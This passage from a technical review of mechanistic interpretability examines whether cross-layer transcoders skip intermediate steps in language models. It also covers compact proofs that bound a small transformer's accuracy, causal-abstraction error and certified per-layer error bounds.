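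They propose measuring each layer's vector separately, so that the penalty for writing to $N$ layers would be about $N$. They had not tested this, but a commenter who tried it on Qwen 3 saw little change in how activity was spread across the layers. This suggests the length penalty is not the main cause of the imbalance, at least in that model. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would prevent long jumps but not a skipped step between neighboring layers.

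### Evidence from trained language models

If cross-layer transcoders take shortcuts in real models, their early features should contribute disproportionately to the reconstruction. Lange and colleagues trained cross-layer and ordinary transcoders for GPT-2 small on 100 million tokens, with 10,000 features per layer and an average of about 12 to 15 active. The first layer of the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the number was similar in every layer of the ordinary transcoders. They trained all the ordinary transcoders jointly, so joint training alone can't explain the difference.

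They then built attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B on a mixture of memorized passages, handwritten prompts and text from the internet. For each layer, they added up the strengths of the positive connections starting from its features. Every layer contributed a similar share of the total in the ordinary transcoders' graphs, but nearly all of it came from the first two layers in the cross-layer transcoder's graphs.

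Both results fit the theory, but Lange and colleagues call them indirect evidence because nobody knows the true steps in these models. A feature that the model computes early and keeps until the end would look the same as a shortcut past the layers in between. The Gemma comparison also used transcoders from different sources, so differences in training may explain some of the gap.

Later results from a larger model make the pattern less clear. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders for the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. For each token, their method activates the 360 highest-scoring features across all layers, so the number per layer can vary. The third layer received 13.8 features on average, more than its low reconstruction error would suggest, and the last layer received 0.9. But layer 16, which is close to the layers that were hardest to reconstruct,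 received the most, with 14.4.

Zhuo and colleagues attribute the extra early features to the small penalty for writing to later layers, as Lange and colleagues had suggested. They also find that features from earlier layers partly reconstruct the last layers' outputs. This supports the idea that early features take over some of the later layers' work, but not the stronger claim that activity always concentrates at the start.

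Their method also produced more complete attribution graphs. Over 100 prompts, the average replacement score was 0.617, compared with 0.577 when every layer had the same number of active features. But this score only measures how little of the influence comes from error terms, not whether the intermediate steps are correct. The lookup table in the toy network has no error, so it would score a perfect 1.

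### Two accounts of a software license

Lange and colleagues also examined how Gemma 2 2B continues the MIT license, a short text that accompanies much open-source software. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell" with almost 100% probability.

In the graph from ordinary transcoders, two groups of features produce this prediction. One promotes forms of the word "sell", and the other promotes present-tense verbs. The second group also activated outside the license, on 11 of 20 new prompts that contained lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. When the researchers moderately reversed this group, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The same change on an invented license shifted the predictions toward words such as "publishing" and "printing".

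The cross-layer transcoder's graph had no counterpart to these verb features. Its features for "sell" connected mainly to features in the first two layers that identified individual tokens or were active almost everywhere. This graph suggests the model has memorized the license, while the other suggests it uses general knowledge of grammar and adds a correction for this text.

The two accounts make different predictions. If the model uses a general verb mechanism here, damaging that mechanism should affect the license as well as ordinary lists of verbs. The steering result supports this, but reversing a feature can push a model into a state it never reaches on its own, so the result doesn't prove that the model normally continues the license this way. Lange and colleagues accept that the cross-layer transcoder might be right in this case and that the intermediate step might be an artifact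 of the ordinary transcoders. A commenter thought the example showed only one missed feature, and Lange replied that the training objective favors such omissions and that more case studies were in progress.

### Checking transcoders against known units

A transcoder can be tested more directly on a language model whose units are already known. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. Most of the neurons they examined had a recognizable meaning. They then trained an ordinary transcoder on the middle layer, with as many features as the MLP had neurons and the same number active at a time.

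The transcoder's normalized squared error was only 0.01. The average cosine similarity between each real neuron's output vector and that of the most similar transcoder feature was 0.71, an angle of about 45 degrees. So the transcoder reproduced the layer's output almost perfectly without recovering all the units that produced it. Rarely active neurons may account for part of this mismatch, because they count as much as other neurons in the similarity average but contribute little to the reconstruction error. The experiment covers one layer at a time, so it doesn't show whether cross-layer transcoders skip steps in this model.

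Comparing separate training runs is another way to find features that may not belong to the model. In one of Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparisons, about 9,800 of 32,000 transcoder features had a close match in a transcoder trained from a different random start. About 7,600 of those matches nearly copied a single neuron. Different features can still validly describe the same computation, as different coordinates can describe the same point. But when a step appears in the graph from one run and not in the other, we can't tell from good reconstruction which graph is right.

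### Whether faithfulness is more than generalization

A commenter on the post argued that faithfulness is about how well a replacement model generalizes to new inputs. They suggested feeding the toy network values other than $+1$ and $-1$ to see whether the cross-layer transcoder's outputs would become wrong and whether the ordinary transcoder would do better.

Lange liked the test and thought it might also work in real language models. The group could not explain why cross-layer transcoders fail on memorized sequences, which should be the easiest, and the test might be related to this failure. But Lange considered faithfulness a stronger requirement than generalization. Two models could multiply all numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would match on every new input, but their internal steps would differ. The commenter replied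 that a wrong account of the steps matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about behavior on new inputs.

The four simplified lookup features show how much the choice of test matters. They agree with the real network on every input between $-1$ and $1$, not just at the endpoints. Let $x$ be the distance between $a$ and $b$, and $y$ the distance between $c$ and $d$, so both are at most 2. The lookup features compute $\text{ReLU}(x+y-3)$, which is zero unless both distances are above 1. The network computes the same value when both distances are above 1, and zero otherwise.

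Testing values such as 0.5 would therefore reveal no difference. Changing an intermediate result reveals one, and so does testing an input far enough outside the range.

| Test | $e$ | $h$ | $i$ in the network | $i$ in the lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a=1,\ b=-1,\ c=-1,\ d=1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, but $d=-1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The first input, with $e$ set to 0 after the first layer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
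| $a=1.5,\ b=-1.5,\ c=-1,\ d=-1$ | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The trained transcoder has different weights and might fail on other inputs.

Another commenter asked whether the steps matter if a one-layer transcoder can give the right output everywhere. Lange answered that such a transcoder can't be faithful because the real circuit has two steps, and that a transcoder is meant to show how the model solved the task, not just reproduce the result.

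The commenters' standard is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict what an unaltered model will output. The accuracy claim also covers interventions, so it requires more. The two multiplication models give the same output for every pair of numbers, but they would respond differently if someone altered a stored carry digit. Researchers can therefore test the consequences of Lange's stronger requirement, as long as they can change the right intermediate result.

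Choosing between explanations by intervention can still be hard. In *how far can observation take us*, researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each to compute XOR, then checked every possible subcircuit. Several gave the right answer on all four inputs, and the best two behaved too similarly to tell apart, even with added noise or inputs far outside the training range.

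The sequel, *poking and editing the circuits*, compared how the full network and each candidate responded to changes in the neurons they shared. One candidate followed the network slightly more closely when the changed values stayed within their normal range. With extreme values, most candidates passed, probably because the neurons' outputs had leveled off. Extreme changes to neurons outside a candidate altered the full network's answer, which neither of the two best candidates predicted. The interventions gave more support to one candidate but did not show that it was a complete account.

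### An error that does not need to grow

Skipping a step is a structural error, unlike the small errors considered earlier, which become serious only if later layers amplify them. The toy network has two layers, and its weights imply that it can't amplify any disturbance by more than a factor of about 4.7. The lookup table makes no error on ordinary inputs, so there is nothing to amplify, but its mistake appears at full size when someone changes $e$.

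In the earlier error recursion, evidence that a model is insensitive limits the stretch factor $K_\ell$. A missing step enters through the fresh error $d_\ell$, which must cover the states an intervention produces. In the example, $d_\ell$ is at least 1 at the second layer, whatever $K_\ell$ is.

If 78 more layers passed the state on unaltered, the account would still be wrong by 1 at the end. A layer that halved every difference would reduce the error to 0.5, but it would also halve the gap between true and false, so the account would still predict the wrong answer.

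## Proofs that put a bound on an explanation's error

A proof of the accuracy claim has to cover every input in a stated set, which testing on examples cannot do. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations to write such proofs for small transformers that output the largest of several numbers. They trained 151 models from different random starting points and developed 102 proof strategies, each of which calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a model's weights.

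These guarantees are about the model's accuracy, not the explanation's error. But each proof has to bound the effect of everything the explanation leaves out, and a proof of the accuracy claim would have to do the same.

### A transformer that finds the largest number

Each model reads four integers from 0 to 63. It has one layer with a single attention head, no MLP, no normalization and about 8,300 weights. On average, the models gave the right answer for 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

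The explanation is that the model attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 1.24, which multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. In the input 12, 50, 7, 47, the number 50 therefore gets about 41 times as much attention as 47. The last number also has a small effect on the output through a path that bypasses attention, and the order of the numbers has a small effect too.

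The attention scores form a table with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the model might attend to. If the explanation were exactly right, all rows would be the same, so the table would have rank 1. The real tables are close to rank 1, with a largest singular value about 620 times the second largest.

### One proof, step by step

The longest proof runs the model on every input. Shorter proofs sort the inputs into groups and check a worst case for each group. In one strategy, a group contains all inputs that have the same largest number $m$, the same last number and the same count of numbers below $m$, where those smaller numbers are all at most $m - g$.

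For every group, the proof calculates four quantities:

- $\alpha$ is the smallest share of attention that $m$ can receive. The proof gets it from a low-rank approximation of the score table, minus a cap on what the approximation leaves out.
- $c_m$ is the most by which attending to $m$ can favor a wrong answer over $m$. It is negative when copying works.
- $c_o$ is the same quantity for attending to the smaller numbers.
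- $s$ is the most that the direct path and the numbers' positions can favor a wrong answer.

If

$$s + \alpha\,c_m + (1-\alpha)\,c_o < 0,$$

the model must be right on the whole group. The proof counts the inputs in all groups that pass and treats the rest as wrong.

In these models, $c_m$ is typically about $-7$ and $c_o$ about 43. If we ignore $s$, the largest number must then receive at least 86% of the attention. When it appears once and the other three numbers are all $g$ below it, it receives 80% for $g = 2$ and 93% for $g = 3$, so a gap of three is enough.

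The approximation's error raises this requirement. For one model, Gross and colleagues showed that the leftover part of the score table differs by at most 5.67 between any two numbers, or about 1.0 after attention's scaling. In the worst case, the smaller numbers get 2.7 times as much attention relative to $m$ as the approximation predicts. A lead of three then guarantees $m$ only 83% of the attention, so the lead has to be at least four.

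### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
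| Group inputs by the lead of the largest number | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with low-rank attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% |
| The same, without multiplying the attention matrices together | 2 million | 31.6% |

The models are equally accurate in every row. A guarantee of 70.2% means the proof leaves the other 29.8% of inputs undecided, and the explanation may still be right about them. The low-rank version saves no computation at this size, because the multiplications it avoids take a lot of computation only in larger models.

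The second proof in the table relies on a property of attention. If the model is right on certain simpler inputs with the same largest and last numbers, it must also be right on inputs that mix their numbers. Checking only the simpler inputs saves more work as the inputs get longer. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, running every input would take about $2^{148}$ operations, but this proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

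More accurate explanations also gave better guarantees for proofs of the same length. Among proofs that used a rank-1 approximation, the guarantee tended to be higher for models whose score table was closer to rank 1. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, this closeness accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee between models.

The theorem covers all inputs but no interventions, and it concerns only whether the model's top answer is right. Even the 95.3% guarantee is therefore much weaker than the accuracy claim.

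### Small errors without structure

The leftover part of the score table is a product of four matrices whose entries look like noise. The proof requires a bound on how much this product can vary between two numbers. Gross and colleagues compared several ways to compute that bound for one model.

| Method | Largest possible difference |
|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices and look | 1.85 |
| Multiply some of them and assume the worst for the rest | 5.67 |
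| Take the largest singular value of the full product | 10.7 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four matrices | 43 |
| Add up absolute entries, one matrix at a time | 97 |
| Multiply the Frobenius norms of the four matrices | 2,732 |

(The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.)

Raising a number by 1 increases the model's attention to it by about 7 in these units. The true leftover is therefore too small to make the model attend more to a smaller number than to the largest. But a cap of 97 allows a leftover big enough to outweigh a difference of 13 between two numbers, and a cap of 2,732 allows one big enough to outweigh the largest possible difference, 63.

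The earlier estimate converts these caps into accuracy. With a cap of 5.67, the largest number must lead by at least four, as it does in about 82% of inputs. With a cap of 97, it must lead by at least 17, as it does in about 32%. The corresponding proofs guarantee 67.5% and 31.6% accuracy on average. The close match in the second case is partly luck, because the estimate ignores the direct path.

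Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless error. Each of the looser methods assumes that the errors of one matrix hit the next in the most harmful way, which is also why multiplied layer bounds are so loose. Multiplying out the matrices would show that this doesn't happen, but it makes the proof longer. A short proof would need a reason why the errors don't combine this way, and Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short reason exists. The problem already appears within a single layer of these models, and they expect it across layers too.

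### What a lens could contribute

These calculations start from the weights and a set of inputs. They require an upper bound on the error from each part the explanation leaves out, and a rule for combining those bounds. None of them uses a lens, and a lens score doesn't provide the bounds or the rule.

In the largest-number models, lens readings are largely unrelated to these caps. Before the attention layer, the vector at the last position contains only the last number and its position, so even the best possible lens could decode the largest number from it only about a quarter of the time. After the layer, the logit lens is the model's own readout, so it is exact by definition. Neither reading measures how much the leftover in the attention scores could change the answer.

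### When the errors of successive simplifications add up

The theory of approximate causal abstraction deals with the interventions that these proofs leave out. *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) states a common definition of the error of a simplified causal model. For an abstraction $\tau$, which translates the detailed model into the simplified one, it is

$$e(\tau) = \max_{i}\; D\big(\tau(P(Y \mid i)),\; P(Y' \mid \tau(i))\big),$$

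where $i$ ranges over the allowed interventions, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are the outcomes in the detailed and simplified models. The two distributions come from the two routes that Beckers and colleagues compare: intervening before translating, and translating before intervening. $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how well one could tell from a sample which of two distributions produced it. It runs from 0 to 1.

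*Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* proves that, with this distance, the total error of successive simplifications is at most the sum of their individual errors. The proof uses the triangle inequality and the fact that processing two distributions in the same way never makes them easier to tell apart.

The second property can fail for other distances, including some that Beckers and colleagues allow. Suppose two outcomes are 1 apart in one description and 2 apart in the next. An error of 1 in the first then becomes an error of 2 in the second. The errors are sure to add up only if no translation increases a distance, which corresponds to a stretch factor of at most 1 in the error recursion.

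The Jensen–Shannon distance avoids this condition, but it is a poor measure for a neural network's internal states. A network without randomness produces one state for each input. If the account predicts a different state, the two are perfectly distinguishable and the distance is 1, whether they differ by 0.001 or by 1,000. Ordinary distance separates small errors from large ones, but bounding it across layers requires knowing how much the layers stretch it. The Jensen–Shannon distance is more useful for comparing the model's output probabilities, but that comparison reveals little about the intermediate states.

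### Certified errors for single layers

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses the term explanatory faithfulness for how well an explanation fits a model. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), presents compact proofs as a way to assess explanations. In this method, a program takes the model's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on the model's performance. Good explanations allow tighter bounds and shorter proofs.

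A bound on performance is only indirect evidence that an explanation has the right steps. The lookup table for the small XOR network gives the right answer on all 16 inputs. Comparing the table with the network on each input would prove that the table is perfectly accurate, but it would not reveal the missing step.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, define faithfulness in a way that specifies the distance and the set of states. A transcoder $T$ is faithful to an MLP $M$ to within $\delta$ if

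$$\lVert M(h) - T(h)\rVert_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \text{ in a set } H.$$

The norm is the largest difference in any single coordinate. The bound limits the new error that one layer introduces, and it holds for every state in $H$, including states that no real input produces.

Ladner and Althoff built $H$ by replacing words in a sentence with synonyms, recording the resulting states and including everything between them. They used software for verifying neural networks to search for the smallest $\delta$ it could prove. They also searched separately for bad cases to see how large the error actually gets. They applied the same method to sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct the residual stream itself from a small number of active features.

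In GPT-2, the certified cap for the first layer's autoencoder was typically below 1, but the synonyms changed the model's own state by similar amounts. The cap also applies to each of 768 coordinates separately, so a cap of 1 allows a total error of length 28. In later layers, both the certified cap and the largest error found by the search increased, so the verifier's weakness can't be the only reason for the increase. Training one middle layer's autoencoder to account for the verifier's results lowered its certified cap by about 90%.

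Ladner and Althoff propose extending this to the whole model by choosing a box of states for each block and proving that every block maps its own box into the next block's box. This resembles the earlier argument about neighborhoods and avoids multiplying stretch factors. They have not yet managed to do this. At layer 6, for example, the set of states was about five times too small. Even if the boxes fitted together, they would contain only the real model's states. An explanation that runs on its own predictions would need larger boxes to leave room for its accumulated errors.

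### Compact proofs for several layers

According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), follow-up work has produced informative compact proofs for small networks trained on modular addition and other group operations. The paper itself outlines a proof for TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a four-layer language model that writes children's stories. The proof uses a crosscoder, a network that reconstructs the states of many layers from one shared set of features.

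The proof follows the error recursion. The fresh error at each layer is the difference between what the layer does to the reconstructed state and what the crosscoder predicts. The paper divides this error into two parts, one from treating each feature separately and the other from interactions between features that affect the same neuron.

The resulting bounds are informative for a single MLP layer, but the researchers do not expect a useful bound for the whole model. They have only partially treated attention and have not yet treated normalization. They reduced the interactions by penalizing them during the crosscoder's training. Keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer then preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's performance, compared with 10% without the penalty. The penalty reduces the fresh errors but not the stretch factors.

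### Estimates in place of worst cases

Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might deal with compounding errors by estimating the typical case instead of assuming the worst. For the four leftover matrices, the product of the Frobenius norms averages about 1,890 across all the models, while the norm of the actual product averages about 13. If the matrices are treated as random and independent, each of the three multiplications should reduce the norm by a factor of about $\sqrt{32}$, because the matrices share dimensions of size 32. This gives an estimate of about 10, close to the true value, without multiplying the matrices.

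The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, is developing more general methods of this kind. Its post *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes passing an approximate probability distribution through a network instead of running it on particular inputs. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), this method estimated the average loss of wide MLPs with random weights much more efficiently than by running them on random inputs. The researchers have not yet extended it to trained networks.

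Training probably makes estimation harder, because it creates dependencies between weights that assuming independence would miss. An estimate also isn't a proof, so although it could support an accuracy claim about average error, it can't rule out a large error on a particular input or after a particular intervention.

### The distance to a frontier model

The strongest guarantees in this line of work concern models with a few thousand weights and a task in which every input has one correct answer. They apply only to those models and inputs. Proving something similar about a frontier language model would first require a formal statement of what counts as a correct output, which hardly exists for ordinary text. It would also require an accurate explanation of a much larger network with MLPs, normalization and many layers. Gross and colleagues leave open whether their approach can scale that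 far, and say this depends largely on whether mechanistic interpretability itself can scale.
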